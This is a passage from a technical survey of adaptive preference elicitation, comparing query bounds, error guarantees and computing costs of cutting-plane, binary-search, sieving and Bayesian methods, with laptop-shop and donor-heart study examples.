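Cutting across the longest axis is meant to keep the set compact but doesn't guarantee it. Wei and colleagues point out that the ellipsoid in the 2004 method was not designed to minimise the distance from its centre to the farthest feasible weight vector. Its axes therefore don't guarantee that the diameter shrinks at any fixed rate. Zilberstein and colleagues report that their version can stall when the target is very precise. Nobody has found a bound for these methods, though these results don't rule one out.

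### Binary search along each axis

Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by controlling the length of the set directly. Weight vectors that sum to one lie in a flat region of d − 1 dimensions, and the algorithm chooses d − 1 perpendicular axes in it. It takes one axis at a time and repeatedly asks a question that cuts the feasible range along that axis in half. It moves to the next axis when the range is no wider than

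2ε/√(d − 1).

At the end, the true weights are inside a box with sides of this length. The distance from the centre of the box to a corner is

½ × √(d − 1) × 2ε/√(d − 1) = ε,

so the centre is an accurate enough estimate. A later cut may shrink the range along an earlier axis further, but it can't widen it.

In the heart study's setting, with weights that sum to one and ε = 0.05, the range on each axis has to shrink to 0.045. No two weight vectors are more than √2 apart, so five halvings on each of the five axes are enough. That makes 25 questions, compared with the minimum of 14 for this target. For the stricter target of 0.05 with weights scaled to length one, seven halvings per axis are enough, which makes 35 questions, compared with a minimum of 19.

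Ge and colleagues state the bound as order d log(√d/ε). Zilberstein and colleagues, who call the method attribute-wise binary search, write it as d log(d/ε). The difference is consistent with the factor of √d lost in converting between the two scales. Both bounds are close to the best possible. The cuts don't have to be exact. A cut that misses the middle by at most a tenth of the range still removes at least two fifths of the range.

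The main assumption is that every answer is right. Ge and colleagues also have a version for random errors, which repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If the vote is too close, the algorithm concludes that the boundary must already be near the true weights and moves on to the next axis. The number of repetitions grows in proportion to

1/(p₀ − ½)²,

where p₀ is the probability of a correct answer when the two options differ in utility by ε/√(d − 1).

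The number of answers needed depends heavily on the kind of error. If people are right 90% of the time however close the options are, asking each of the 25 questions nine times gives a 98% chance that every majority is right, for 225 answers in total. With logit choice and γ = 10, people comparing options that differ by 0.022 are right only 56% of the time. Even for a 95% chance that every majority is right, Ge and colleagues' formula then requires about 8,000 repetitions of each question. Their bound is conservative, but a plain majority vote would still need more than 600. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of repetitions, whereas with exact answers it adds only one question per axis. The theorem shows that learning is possible under logit noise, but the method requires too many answers for a practical interview.

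### Perpendicular cuts in an enclosing ball

Wei and colleagues stay closer to the polyhedral method and choose new directions as the feasible set changes shape. Each round of their coordinate-wise method finds the smallest ball that encloses the set, then makes d − 1 mutually perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre, one per question.

A disc shows why the method treats these cuts as a unit. One cut through the centre leaves a half-disc, which is still as long as the full disc because the cut itself is a diameter. Only after a second, perpendicular cut does the remaining quarter fit into a smaller disc, with 71% of the original radius. In general, a round of d − 1 cuts leaves a set that fits into a ball of radius

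r √(1 − 1/(d − 1)),

where r is the radius before the round and d is at least 3. The result holds for any set of perpendicular directions. Wei and colleagues suggest starting with the longest axis of an enclosing ellipsoid.

The questioner also needs a pair of options that produces each planned cut. Write v for the first d − 1 weights, c for the centre of the ball and α for the direction of the cut. The two options should differ by −α·c on the last attribute and by α_i − α·c on each of the others. Their difference in utility is α·(v − c), which is zero exactly on the planned cut. With three attributes, c = (0.4, 0.3) and a cut on the first weight, one option must be better by 0.6 on the first attribute and worse by 0.4 on the other two, so the options tie when the first weight is 0.4. The laptop pairs in the halving example followed the same formula.

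With six attributes, five questions reduce a full ball to 1/32 of its volume but reduce the guaranteed radius by only 11%. If the search starts from all non-negative weights that sum to one, the formula gives an upper limit of 33 rounds, or 165 questions, to guarantee that every remaining weight vector is within 0.05 of the true one, measured on the first five weights. For large d, the bound is of order d² log(1/ε), compared with d log(d/ε) for binary search.

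Much of this gap probably comes from the proof. After each round, the proof replaces the remaining piece with a full ball, which restores most of the volume that the answers removed. Binary search keeps the same axes throughout, so its proof can add up the halvings. In numerical experiments, Wei and colleagues found convergence comparable to that of the 2004 method. They acknowledge that requiring a full set of perpendicular cuts in every round may make the average cut less effective.

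Product designers can use the same bound to determine whether a customer wants more or less of each attribute, which is given by the sign of its weight. Guaranteeing the right sign for every weight takes more queries when the smallest weight, in absolute value, is close to zero.

### Iterative sieving and the hybrid

In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) search over the options instead of the weights. Their iterative sieving algorithm, which the heart study adapted, looks for the best of N options by repeatedly having the person sort a random sample and discarding the options that the sorted order rules out.

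How much can be inferred from a sorted sample depends on the list's conic dimension, k. This is the length of the longest sequence of options in which the order of the earlier options never implies how the next one compares with the first. The algorithm includes each option in the sample with probability 2k/N, so a sample has about 2k members. Each round then removes at least half of the list on average.

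Suppose we go through the list from best to worst and call an option "open" if the sampled options above it don't settle its comparison with the best one. Each open option enters the sample with probability 2k/N, and each one that does extends a sequence of the kind that defines k. Such a sequence has at most k members, so the expected number of open options times 2k/N is at most k. The expected number of open options is therefore at most N/2, and the algorithm can discard all the others.

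Sorting a sample takes order k log k comparisons and the list needs about log N rounds, which gives a total of order

k log k log N.

Zilberstein and colleagues turn this into a method for estimating weights by using a fine grid of profiles of length one as the list. A person's best profile of length one is their own weight vector, so finding the best profile also finds the weights. Choosing any other profile of length one loses utility equal to half its squared distance from the true weights. Some profile on the grid is within ε/√2 of the true weights, so choosing it loses at most ε²/4. The sieving may lose another ε²/4, for a total of at most ε²/2, which means the chosen profile is within ε of the true weights. The algorithm carries the best profile from each round into the next sample, which prevents the small losses from adding up over the rounds.

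On this grid, both log N and the relevant approximate version of k are of order d log(1/ε). The expected number of questions is therefore of order

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)).

The constants make this bound very cautious. For d = 6 and ε = 0.05, the formula behind it allows k to be as high as 118. A single round would then require sorting about 236 profiles, which takes roughly 1,500 comparisons. The simulated interviews needed far fewer questions, but still over 100, which is too many for most volunteers.

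The heart study's hybrid algorithm starts sieving if the feasible set is still too large after T analytic-centre cuts (T = 30 in the study). It first picks the grid profile that is best at the analytic centre and removes every profile that can't beat it under any weights still feasible. Each round of sieving then combines the earlier cuts with the new sorted order to rule out more of the remaining profiles.

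These extra removals require no questions, so they can't increase the number of rounds in the analysis. The hybrid's bound is the sieving bound plus T, which is slightly worse than the bound for sieving alone and much worse than the one for binary search. In simulations, though, the hybrid needed about as few questions as binary search. Zilberstein and colleagues preferred it mainly because it handled wrong answers better.

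### When the questioner can only show a fixed catalogue

Binary search, the coordinate-wise method and sieving on a grid all require made-up options. A shop that can only show its own stock may never learn the weights. With laptops E, F and G, the three possible comparisons tie at w1 = 0.43, 0.5 and 0.57. If a buyer's true weight is 0.3, these comparisons can't narrow the feasible interval further than 0 to 0.43. A realistic goal is therefore to rank the catalogue or find its best item.

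In 2011 Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak studied how to rank N items by their distance from a person's ideal point in d dimensions. Linear utility is the limiting case in which the ideal point is infinitely far away. They added the items one by one and asked only for comparisons that earlier answers had not already settled. If all possible rankings are equally likely, this takes slightly more than d log N comparisons on average. For 1,000 items and six attributes, d log₂ N is about 60, while ordinary sorting takes around 10,000 comparisons. An unlucky arrangement of items can require far more comparisons than the average.

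Daniel Kane, Shachar Lovett, Shay Moran and Jiapeng Zhang studied the worst case in 2017. Suppose a shop sells one all-round laptop and 1,000 specialist models, each better than the all-rounder for only a small group of buyers, with no overlap between the groups. A questioner who compares the all-rounder with one specialist at a time may need 1,000 questions. But if the groups are spread evenly around the edge of a round feasible set, comparing two specialists can rule out half of those remaining, so about ten questions find the best specialist and one more compares it with the all-rounder. Kane and colleagues proved that comparisons reduce the number of questions in this way whenever the items' coordinates have limited precision or the items keep a minimum distance from the decision boundary. If neither condition holds, the number of questions can grow in proportion to the size of the catalogue.

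Cohen-Addad and colleagues adapted this framework to finding the best item. The k log k log N bound for sieving applies to any fixed catalogue. If d yes-or-no features describe the products, k is at most of order d log d. The total is then of order d² up to logarithms, even for a catalogue that contains a large share of the 2^d possible products. With 20 features and about a million products, k is at most 168, and the analysis gives around 30,000 comparisons. Checking every product against the best so far would take about a million. Both are far more than a single customer could answer, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

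Sorting the catalogue takes fewer comparisons when the weights are small whole numbers. If every weight is a whole number between −B and B, order dB log(dB) comparisons are enough. Each tie between two products gives a direction in which utility doesn't change, and the algorithm uses these directions to infer other ties.

The classical volume argument also applies again when the catalogue is fixed. Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe a second algorithm that encloses the possible weights in an ellipsoid and finds the product that would be best at its centre. The person then reviews a short list of comparisons that, if all correct, prove this product is best. If they confirm them all, the search ends. If they reject one, that comparison becomes a cut that removes the centre.

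The target is the region of all weight vectors that rank the catalogue as the person does. Every cut comes from a comparison between two products in the catalogue, so no cut can pass through this region. If coordinates have limited precision, the region has a minimum volume, so the volume argument guarantees that the search ends. For yes-or-no features, the bound on the number of queries is of order d⁵, up to logarithmic factors. This is worse than the bound for sieving, but it doesn't depend on random sampling.

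### Average-case results for Bayesian questioners

A Bayesian questioner may aim for a short interview on average rather than in the worst case, but this hardly lowers the minimum number of questions if all weights are equally likely. An error-free answer to a two-option question provides at most one bit, and locating a vector of six weights with length one to within 0.05 takes about 18.2 bits. The interview therefore needs at least 18.2 questions on average and 19 in the worst case. An informative prior reduces the number more, by about ten questions if earlier respondents show that the weights almost certainly lie in a region with a thousandth of the volume.

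Most Bayesian methods are greedy and don't plan ahead. In 2004 Sanjoy Dasgupta compared a greedy questioner with the best possible strategy for identifying one candidate from a finite list, given exact answers and a fixed set of available questions. The greedy questioner always picks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. If the best strategy needs Q* questions on average, the greedy one needs at most

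4 Q* ln(1/p),

where p is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. Greedy choices can lose because an even split now may leave two groups that no available question divides well.

With 1,000 equally likely types of customer, the formula implies that the greedy questioner may need up to 28 times as many questions as the best strategy. If every question can split the remaining types evenly, ten questions are enough and no strategy can do noticeably better. Dasgupta's guarantee therefore matters mostly when the set of questions is restricted. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause later derived guarantees for greedy strategies from a more general property called adaptive submodularity. Under this property, the expected benefit of a question never grows as more answers come in.

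Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, prove a stronger result for noisy answers. They assume that the chance of each mistake depends only on which option is truly best, and not on how much better it is. The expected reduction in entropy from one question then has a fixed upper limit C, the channel capacity of information theory. After K questions, the expected entropy of the weights is at least

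H − KC,

where H is the entropy of the prior. A questioner who can construct a question with the ideal split every time reaches this limit exactly. The greedy rule is then optimal for an interview of any length, because earlier answers have no effect on how much the next question can reduce entropy.

Suppose a person gives the true answer with probability a and otherwise picks one of the m options at random. The ideal question makes all m options equally likely to be the true favourite, and

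C = log₂ m − h,

where h is the entropy, in bits, of the person's choice when the true favourite is known. For two options and a = 0.8, the person is right 90% of the time and C is the same 0.53 bits as in the laptop interview. Removing the 18.2 bits from the example above then takes at least 34 questions on average, nearly twice as many as with exact answers. A question with four options and the same a provides 1.15 bits, if choosing among four doesn't make people more careless.

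A shop with a limited catalogue usually can't produce the ideal split, but small departures from it lose little information. Pallone and colleagues show that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. In the two-option example, a 60/40 split loses only about 3% of the information, compared with about a third for an 80/20 split.

Entropy has the same limitation as volume. In this model, a question's expected entropy reduction depends only on how it splits the probability, not on the direction of the cut. Cutting the rectangle lengthwise every time would therefore count as optimal, even though one combination of weights would remain as uncertain as before. The theorem guarantees a steady gain in information but does not bound the error in the weights.

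The steady gain and logarithmic query counts also require a response model in which answers stay reliable on close comparisons. With logit choice, answers become less reliable as the estimate approaches the true weights, because the options in a balanced question become nearly equal in utility. In Sauré and Vielma's approximation, a balanced question reduces the volume by 11% when the standard deviation of the utility difference is 1, but by only 0.1% when it is 0.1. Halving the error then takes roughly four times as many answers, as it does in a survey.

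### The bounds compared

In the table, d is the number of attributes, ε the permitted error in the weights and N the size of the catalogue.

| Result | Assumptions | Bound on questions | Every person or on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting minimum, Zilberstein and colleagues | Exact answers | At least order d log(1/ε) | Worst case: some person needs this many |
| Analytic-centre cuts | Answers correct within a margin | None in advance | Error certificate for every person, after the answers |
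| Binary search on each axis, Ge and colleagues | Exact answers, made-up options | Order d log(d/ε) | Every person |
| Coordinate-wise method, Wei and colleagues | Exact answers, made-up options | Order d² log(1/ε) | Every person |
| Sieving on a grid, Zilberstein and colleagues | Exact answers, made-up options | Order d² log²(1/ε), up to logarithms | Every person, averaged over the random samples |
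| Hybrid, Zilberstein and colleagues | As for sieving on a grid | Sieving bound plus T | As for sieving on a grid |
| Sieving a catalogue, Cohen-Addad and colleagues | Exact answers, conic dimension k | Order k log k log N to find the best item | Every person, averaged over the random samples |
| Ranking a catalogue, Jamieson and Nowak | Exact answers, all possible rankings equally likely | About d log N | Average over rankings |
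| Greedy splitting, Dasgupta | Exact answers, finite list of candidates, known prior | At most 4 ln(1/p) times the best average | Average over the prior |
| Entropy pursuit, Pallone and colleagues | Known prior, error rates that ignore closeness, made-up options | At least b/C to remove b bits of entropy | Average over the prior |

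## What each guarantee promises and when it fails

The number of questions a method needs depends on what the questioner wants to claim at the end. The usual claims are that the true weights lie in a certain set, that they lie in a certain region with 95% probability, or that an option loses at most a certain amount of utility. The table gives an example of each for the laptop buyer with w1 = 0.3, after the five correct answers in the earlier interviews.

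| Claim | Assumptions | Where probability comes in |
|---|---|---|
| w1 is between 0.281 and 0.313 | Linear utility, five correct answers | Nowhere |
| w1 is between 0.11 and 0.45, with 95% probability | Linear utility, a uniform prior, independent mistakes in 10% of answers | Over buyers drawn from the prior who give these answers |
| Laptop G loses nothing compared with E or F | Linear utility, five correct answers, no other laptops in stock | Nowhere |

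The certified interval is one-eleventh as wide as the credible region (the middle 95% of the posterior), mostly because the certificate assumes the buyer made no mistakes.

Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, name two strong assumptions behind regret guarantees: the person never errs, and the questioner is searching the right family of utility functions. A buyer can roughly check the first by rereading their five choices. A credible region depends instead on whether the buyer is a typical draw from somebody else's prior, which they can't tell from their own answers.

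### A 95% region for an unusual buyer

Suppose a shop knows from earlier sales that its customers' weights on quality, w1, follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. A new customer answers two well-placed comparisons, which under logit choice with γ = 10 provide about as much information as one measurement of w1 with a standard error of 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives an estimate that is 80% the population mean and 20% the measurement, and the 95% region is this estimate plus or minus 0.175.

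For a customer whose true w1 is 0.2, the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 95% region contains 0.2 only if the estimate is 0.375 or lower, which happens in 5% of interviews.

| True w1 | Standard deviations from the average customer | Region contains it, 2 comparisons | Region contains it, 25 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | over 99.9% | 97% |
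| 0.4 | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5% | 76% |

The calculation is correct. Averaged over all customers, the region contains the true weight exactly 95% of the time, because coverage above 95% for the many ordinary customers offsets lower coverage for the few unusual ones.

The shop could ignore the prior and report the measurement plus or minus 0.39. That interval would contain a customer's weight 95% of the time, whatever the weight, but it covers most of the range from 0 to 1. Using the prior makes the region less than half as wide, but the region then misses the weights of unusual customers more often. This is probably acceptable for a shop. In a survey about donor hearts, though, the participants whose weights the region misses would be the ones with minority views.

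### Losing little without knowing the weights

A small loss from a decision is different from a small error in the weights, but the two are exactly related when the list contains every non-negative profile of length one. In that case, recommending û to a person with weights u, also of length one, loses 1 − û·u. Since |û − u|² = |û|² + |u|² − 2û·u = 2 − 2û·u, the loss is half the squared distance between û and u, and maximum regret is half the square of the largest such distance.

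If the questioner estimates the laptop buyer's w1 as 0.35 instead of 0.3, the two weight vectors, scaled to length one, are 0.089 apart, and the loss is 0.004. Doubling the error in the weights quadruples the loss, so a questioner who cares only about decisions can tolerate fairly inaccurate weights. But with this list, any remaining uncertainty about the weights leaves some regret, because each possible direction of the weights has its own best profile.

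With a short list, however, maximum regret can reach zero while the weights are still uncertain. In the shop with laptops E, F and G, two correct answers brought the maximum regret of G to zero, although w1 could still be anything from 0 to 0.43. Wang and Boutilier state that, in general, regret reaches zero once the feasible set lies inside the region where a single decision is optimal.

Now the shop adds laptop H, which scores 0.6 on quality and 0.8 on price. The difference in utility is

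u(G) − u(H) = 0.1 − 0.5w1,

so G is the worse laptop for anyone with w1 above 0.2. Its maximum regret rises from zero to 0.11, and at the true weight of 0.3 it loses 0.05. The customer's answers were all correct. The old bound simply compared G with the old rivals, and H wasn't among them. (Withdrawing E or F would have done no harm, since fewer rivals can't increase regret.)

A certificate about the weights does carry over. If the questioner knows that w1 is between 0.281 and 0.313, H beats G throughout the interval, so the shop can change its recommendation without asking another question. This is why Zilberstein and colleagues estimate the weights themselves.

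The Bayesian counterpart to a regret bound is the expected loss, an average that can hide a rare large loss. For a customer whose answers are 90% accurate and who picked B over A and then G over F, the expected loss from recommending G was 0.005. Over nine tenths of this comes from the 1.4% of such customers whose w1 is above 0.5; these customers lose 0.35 on average.

### Wrong priors and wrong error rates

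So far the prior has matched the customers. Suppose the shop starts selling to students, whose weights average 0.3 with the same spread, but keeps its old prior centred on 0.5. After two comparisons, its 95% regions contain the true weight for only 57% of students. After 25 comparisons they do so for 85%, as the answers gradually outweigh the prior.

Surveying more students doesn't have the same effect. With two comparisons each, the average of their estimates is 0.46 instead of 0.3, however many take part, because the same prior pulls every estimate in the same direction. Estimates with certificates are safer to average, because Zilberstein and colleagues show that if each participant's estimate is within ε of the truth, so is the average.

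The shape of a learned prior can also be wrong. In the heart study, the weight on the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, such as those with blood type O, had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16 across the 26 participants. A normal prior with those values would give a 27% chance to a negative weight, which the study's model rules out. It would also make a weight of 0.6 very unlikely, at more than three standard deviations above the mean, although such a large spread among non-negative weights suggests that a few participants had weights far above average.

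Sauré and Vielma report that their ellipsoidal method kept its advantage over other geometric methods when the prior was not centred on the true population mean. This supports the accuracy of its estimates relative to those methods, but it doesn't establish that its 95% regions contain the true preferences 95% of the time.

If the questioner assumes too low an error rate, it becomes overconfident. Suppose a person gives the same answer to a question three times, and both possible answers were equally likely to be right beforehand. If the questioner assumes 90% accuracy, it calculates about a 1 in 730 chance that the answer is wrong. If the true accuracy is 70%, the chance is about 1 in 14. More answers will not correct this, because the questioner interprets each new one with the same wrong error rate. Overestimating the error rate is safer because it makes the stated probabilities too cautious,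 though the interview runs longer than it needs to.

A wrong assumption about noise may harm recommendations less than it harms stated probabilities. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) tests a method that uses feasible sets and minimises regret on real data. When the noise level assumed in choosing questions differed from the noise in the simulated answers, worst-case regret and the true rank of the recommended option both became only mildly worse. This is consistent with losses growing as the square of errors in the weights, at least for moderate mistakes about the noise.

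### The choices behind a feasible set

A cutting-plane method also requires choices that the answers can't justify, starting with the initial feasible set. Requiring non-negative weights assumes that everyone agrees which direction is better on every attribute. Buyers disagree about laptop screen size, for example. If larger screens score higher, the weights of a buyer who wants a small one are outside the set before the first question, and the final certificate will be false even if every answer is correct.

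A uniform weighting over the set, which several methods use to choose questions, isn't neutral either. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) points out that drawing each weight uniformly and then dividing by the sum produces too many vectors near the centre. With two attributes, this procedure puts w1 between 1/3 and 2/3 in 50% of draws, compared with 33% when drawing w1 itself uniformly and 41% when drawing a uniform direction for a vector of length one. The choice of sampling method affects which questions look balanced, but not the certificate.

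The tolerance δ directly affects the certificate, and every value has a drawback. In the heart study, judging by participants' estimated weights, even δ = 0.1 would not have accommodated about 6% of their clear preferences on the check questions. Yet if answers are exact and options are 0.3 apart, a tolerance of 0.1 would only keep every weight vector in the permitted set within 0.33 of the true one, so we would learn little about the true weights.

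Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) warn in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* that rounding the numbers displayed in a nearly tied comparison can reverse the inequality that the answer adds.

### When utility is not linear

Linear utility allows a very good score on one attribute to make up for a poor score on another, but some people don't choose that way. Suppose a buyer scores laptops on quality and price, and gives 90% of the weight to whichever score is lower and 10% to the higher one, a form of ordered weighted averaging. The shop stocks an all-rounder, J, which scores 0.5 on both attributes, and two specialists, K and L. K scores 0.9 on quality and 0.3 on price, and L scores the reverse. This buyer values J at 0.50 and each specialist at 0.36.

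Before asking any questions, minimax regret recommends J, which happens to be right. The next question compares J with K, and the buyer truthfully picks J. For a linear utility function, that answer means w1 is below 1/3, and L is the best laptop for all such weights. The method therefore switches from J to L and certifies a loss of zero, but the real loss is 0.14.

A question comparing J with L would expose the problem. The buyer would pick J again, which for a linear utility function means that w1 is above 2/3. No weight fits both answers. But if a method treats the first answer as certain, that answer already implies that the buyer prefers L, so the method never includes the question.

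The Bayesian approach can ask the question, but it doesn't explain the answer any better. With a uniform prior and 90% accuracy, the posterior after both answers assigns 47% probability each to w1 below 1/3 and w1 above 2/3. The posterior mean of w1 is 0.5, which makes K and L worth 0.6 each and J worth 0.5. No linear weights make J the best of the three, so the method can never recommend it, however often the buyer chooses it.

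The posterior alone doesn't show this kind of conflict, because Bayesian updating rescales the probabilities to sum to one after every answer. Adam and Destercke therefore object that updating hides the conflict, but the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of the answers under the model, does show it. Here that probability is 6% for the pair of answers, compared with an average of 25% for the four possible pairs. A questioner who tracks it can use a low value as a warning, though a low value can also be bad luck.

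The failure may appear only after many questions. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. They then used a polyhedral method that assumed undistorted probabilities to question this person about gambles. The true value function was still in the feasible set after 30 questions but outside it after 40. A more precise set tolerates less error in the model, so the longer interview made the guarantee false. The experiment is about attitudes to risk, but the same reasoning applies to attribute weights.

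One remedy is to use a larger family of utility functions that is still linear in the unknown numbers. Zhang and colleagues represent a curve by its increases over successive segments, and the polyhedral method then cuts the space of those increases. This requires more questions, because giving each of six attributes its own five-segment curve replaces six unknown weights with 30 unknown increases. By the earlier counting formula, again leaving out the constant, the minimum number of two-way answers for ε = 0.05 rises from about 22 to about 125.

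### What happens without any structure

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that monotonicity, the most general assumption one might hope to use, is too weak. Under monotonicity, a higher score on any attribute is never worse if the other scores stay the same.

When the number of attributes is even, some profiles of length one have the same positive score on half of the attributes and zero on the rest. There are 20 such profiles for six attributes and 184,756 for 20 attributes. No other profile of length one is at least as good as one of these on every attribute, so a monotone utility function can give any subset of them a utility of 1 and every other profile of length one a utility of 0.

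Suppose a person likes exactly one of them. Every comparison that leaves it out is a tie, so a questioner who can only show profiles of length one may need about 92,000 comparisons to find it. But if utility is linear, every answer rules out some weights, and those weights also affect all the other comparisons.

The theorem concerns the problem of finding a profile that maximises the sum of two people's utilities, where each person has their own selection. Finding one would reveal whether the two selections overlap. Determining whether they overlap is a classic problem in communication complexity, the study of how much information separate parties must exchange to compute something together. The number of bits they need grows in proportion to the number of possible items, even if the procedure may fail a third of the time. A three-way answer carries at most 1.6 bits, so the number of questions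 must grow exponentially with d.

This is a good reason to assume some structure, but not a reason to assume linearity in particular. The proof uses all-or-nothing tastes and requires an exact optimum, so it does not apply to mildly curved utility functions or approximately good choices. It also matters little for the heart study, where six attributes give only 20 of the awkward profiles.

### Between a set and a probability

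Some methods are designed to keep the worst-case reasoning of a feasible set without ruling out any weights completely. Adam and Destercke use possibility theory, which gives each weight vector a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. Unlike probabilities, the degrees needn't sum to 1. If the questioner has confidence 0.7 in an answer, weights that fit it keep a possibility of 1, and weights that contradict it get 0.3. Multiplying the degrees is one way to combine several answers.

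The method then averages maximum regret over the levels of possibility. When the laptop buyer picks B over A with confidence 0.7, the weights with possibility 1 are those below 0.5, and all weights have a possibility of at least 0.3. For laptop G in the shop with E, F and G, this gives

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.245,

compared with 0.05 if the answer were certain. G is still the recommendation, since F comes to 0.30, but the reported figure is much more cautious.

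Conflicts between answers remain visible because the possibility degrees are not rescaled. Suppose one answer puts w1 above 0.5 and another puts it below 0.4, both with confidence 0.7. No weight then has a possibility above 0.3, and the shortfall of 0.7 from full possibility measures the inconsistency. In simulations where people answered at random 30% of the time, this measure sometimes revealed a conflict by the third question. Stopping at that point with a confidence of 0.7 left an average true regret of 0.044, compared with 0.105 for the ordinary regret method.

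Adam and Destercke slightly overstate their case when they say that their method keeps the guarantees of the feasible set without its strong assumptions. The averaged regret is a valid upper bound as long as the answers are right. A single wrong answer doesn't contradict any other answer, so the inconsistency measure doesn't detect it. For example, a buyer with w1 = 1 who picked B by mistake would lose 0.70 from laptop G, not 0.245. The measure also can't distinguish a careless person from a wrong model. It reacted strongly to simulated people who cared mainly about an option's worst score, and slowly to people whose choices resembled a weighted sum. Repeating the conflicting questions might help to tell carelessness from a wrong model, since a random mistake will usually not recur.

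Escamocher and colleagues dispense with both the prior and the confidence levels. They sample several thousand weight vectors and count how many answers each one contradicts. The vectors within κ contradictions of the lowest count remain plausible, and the interview ends when all of these agree on the best option. The probability in their guarantee is over one person's mistakes, so it applies to unusual people as much as to typical ones. If mistakes are independent with a rate of at most ρ, below one half, and one of the N sampled vectors gives the same answers as the person's true weights, the chance of a wrong recommendation is at most

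N λ^(κ+1) / (1 − λ), where λ = e^(−2(½ − ρ)²).

This goes to zero as κ grows, but it guarantees nothing at the values used in practice. With N = 4,000, ρ = 0.1 and κ = 2, the formula gives about 5,600, although a probability cannot exceed 1, and κ would have to be 39 to bring it below 5%. The method nevertheless found the best option in 1,292 of 1,300 simulated interviews with 10% wrong answers. Regret-based elicitation found it in 60% of interviews with three criteria and 28% with six. With κ fixed at 2, the new method's accuracy fell to 88% when a quarter of the answers were wrong, so the questioner still needs a rough idea of the error rate to choose κ.

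## What each approach costs to compute

After each answer, the program has to update its information about the weights and then choose the next question, while the person waits. How long the update takes depends on how the program represents the weights, and how long the choice takes depends mainly on how many possible questions it evaluates.

### Updating a feasible set

Recording an answer is almost free, because the program only adds one inequality to a list. Finding the new analytic centre takes more work, usually by Newton's method. From a point v inside the set, each step moves to

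v − H⁻¹g,

where g is the slope of the barrier at v and H is its matrix of curvatures. After the laptop buyer's first answer, the barrier is −log w1 − log(1 − w1) − log(0.5 − w1), up to a constant. Starting from the midpoint, 0.25, the first step leads to 0.2105 and the second to 0.2113, which is correct to four decimal places. With six attributes and 30 answers, a step takes roughly a thousand multiplications. The same matrix H gives the longest axis, so the direction of the next cut costs very little extra.

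Linear programs handle most other calculations on the set. Computing the box in the heart study's stopping test means finding the smallest and largest feasible value of each weight, which takes 12 linear programs for six weights. Each one is fast, but a naive minimax regret calculation solves one for every ordered pair of options, or about 100 million for 10,000 options.

Exact volumes and centroids are much harder to compute. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Luis Rademacher proved the same for the centroid in 2007. One source of difficulty is that a solid with few faces can have very many corners. With six attributes and 30 answers, the feasible set has at most 36 faces and 1,056 corners, few enough for a computer to list. With 20 attributes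 and 30 answers, the number of corners could reach 547 million.

The coordinate-wise method of Wei and colleagues has a similar problem. It computes each question from a short formula, but it must first find the smallest ball that encloses every corner of the set. Random sampling can approximate a volume or centroid well, but sampling from the feasible set is much the same calculation as Bayesian sampling with a uniform prior.

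Allowing for wrong answers makes the update harder. In Bertsimas and O'Hair's method, a weight vector may contradict a fraction ρ of the k answers. One can write this with a variable b_i for each answer that is either 0 or 1:

z_i·w ≥ −M b_i, and b_1 + … + b_k ≤ ρk,

where z_i is the chosen option minus the rejected one and M is large enough to switch the constraint off when b_i = 1. Finding a centre is now a mixed-integer problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Newton's method alone can't solve it. A solver has to search over which answers to ignore, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the length of the interview.

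### Updating a posterior

Calculating a posterior mean requires averaging over every possible weight vector. A grid with 20 values per weight has 64 million points for six weights and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve, so programs use one of several approximations.

**Sampling** replaces the distribution with hundreds or thousands of weight vectors drawn from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard technique, moves from one vector to the next, visiting more probable regions more often. Sauré and Vielma ran four chains of 5,000 draws each to get accurate posteriors for their simulated respondents, but found this too slow to use between questions.

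Bourdache and colleagues reduce the computation needed for sampling by treating the noisy utility difference behind an answer as an unknown number. If this number were known, a normal distribution over the weights could be updated exactly, as in ordinary regression. So the program repeatedly draws a weight vector and then a utility difference consistent with the answer. Finally, it averages the resulting normal distributions.

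**Moment matching** replaces the posterior after each answer with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. Guo and Sanner's version treats the weights as independent, so it stores two numbers per weight. With 100 weights, that is 200 numbers instead of the 5,150 needed for a normal distribution with all its correlations. Attributes on which the two options agree drop out of the update because they cancel in the utility difference.

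Sauré and Vielma's method keeps the correlations and needs only one-dimensional integrals, however many weights there are. These integrals took negligible time in their tests. They are one-dimensional because each question compares two options, and a question with r options needs an integral in r − 1 dimensions. The approximation also loses very little accuracy. On a scale where the weights have an average size of 1, its estimates differed from the sampled ones by about 0.01, while their average distance from the true weights ranged from 0.37 to 1.10.

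**Variational inference** chooses a convenient family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This turns an integration problem into an optimisation problem. Wang and colleagues use it after every answer. If the family is normal, predicting an answer is also easy. With normal noise of variance σ² on each option's utility, *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* gives the probability that the person picks the first option as

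Φ(m / √(v + 2σ²)),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the utility difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The mixture of polyhedra avoids a normal approximation but becomes slow in long interviews, because it requires computing an analytic centre and longest axis for every polyhedron, and there can be up to 65,536 of them after 16 questions. At a millisecond per polyhedron, that takes over a minute, and after 20 questions it takes about 17 minutes. This growth comes from representing the posterior as a mixture of polyhedra. With a fixed error rate, the exact posterior density at any weight vector is proportional to a product of one factor per answer, so a sampling method can compute this product without listing any polyhedra.

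### Why choosing the question takes longer
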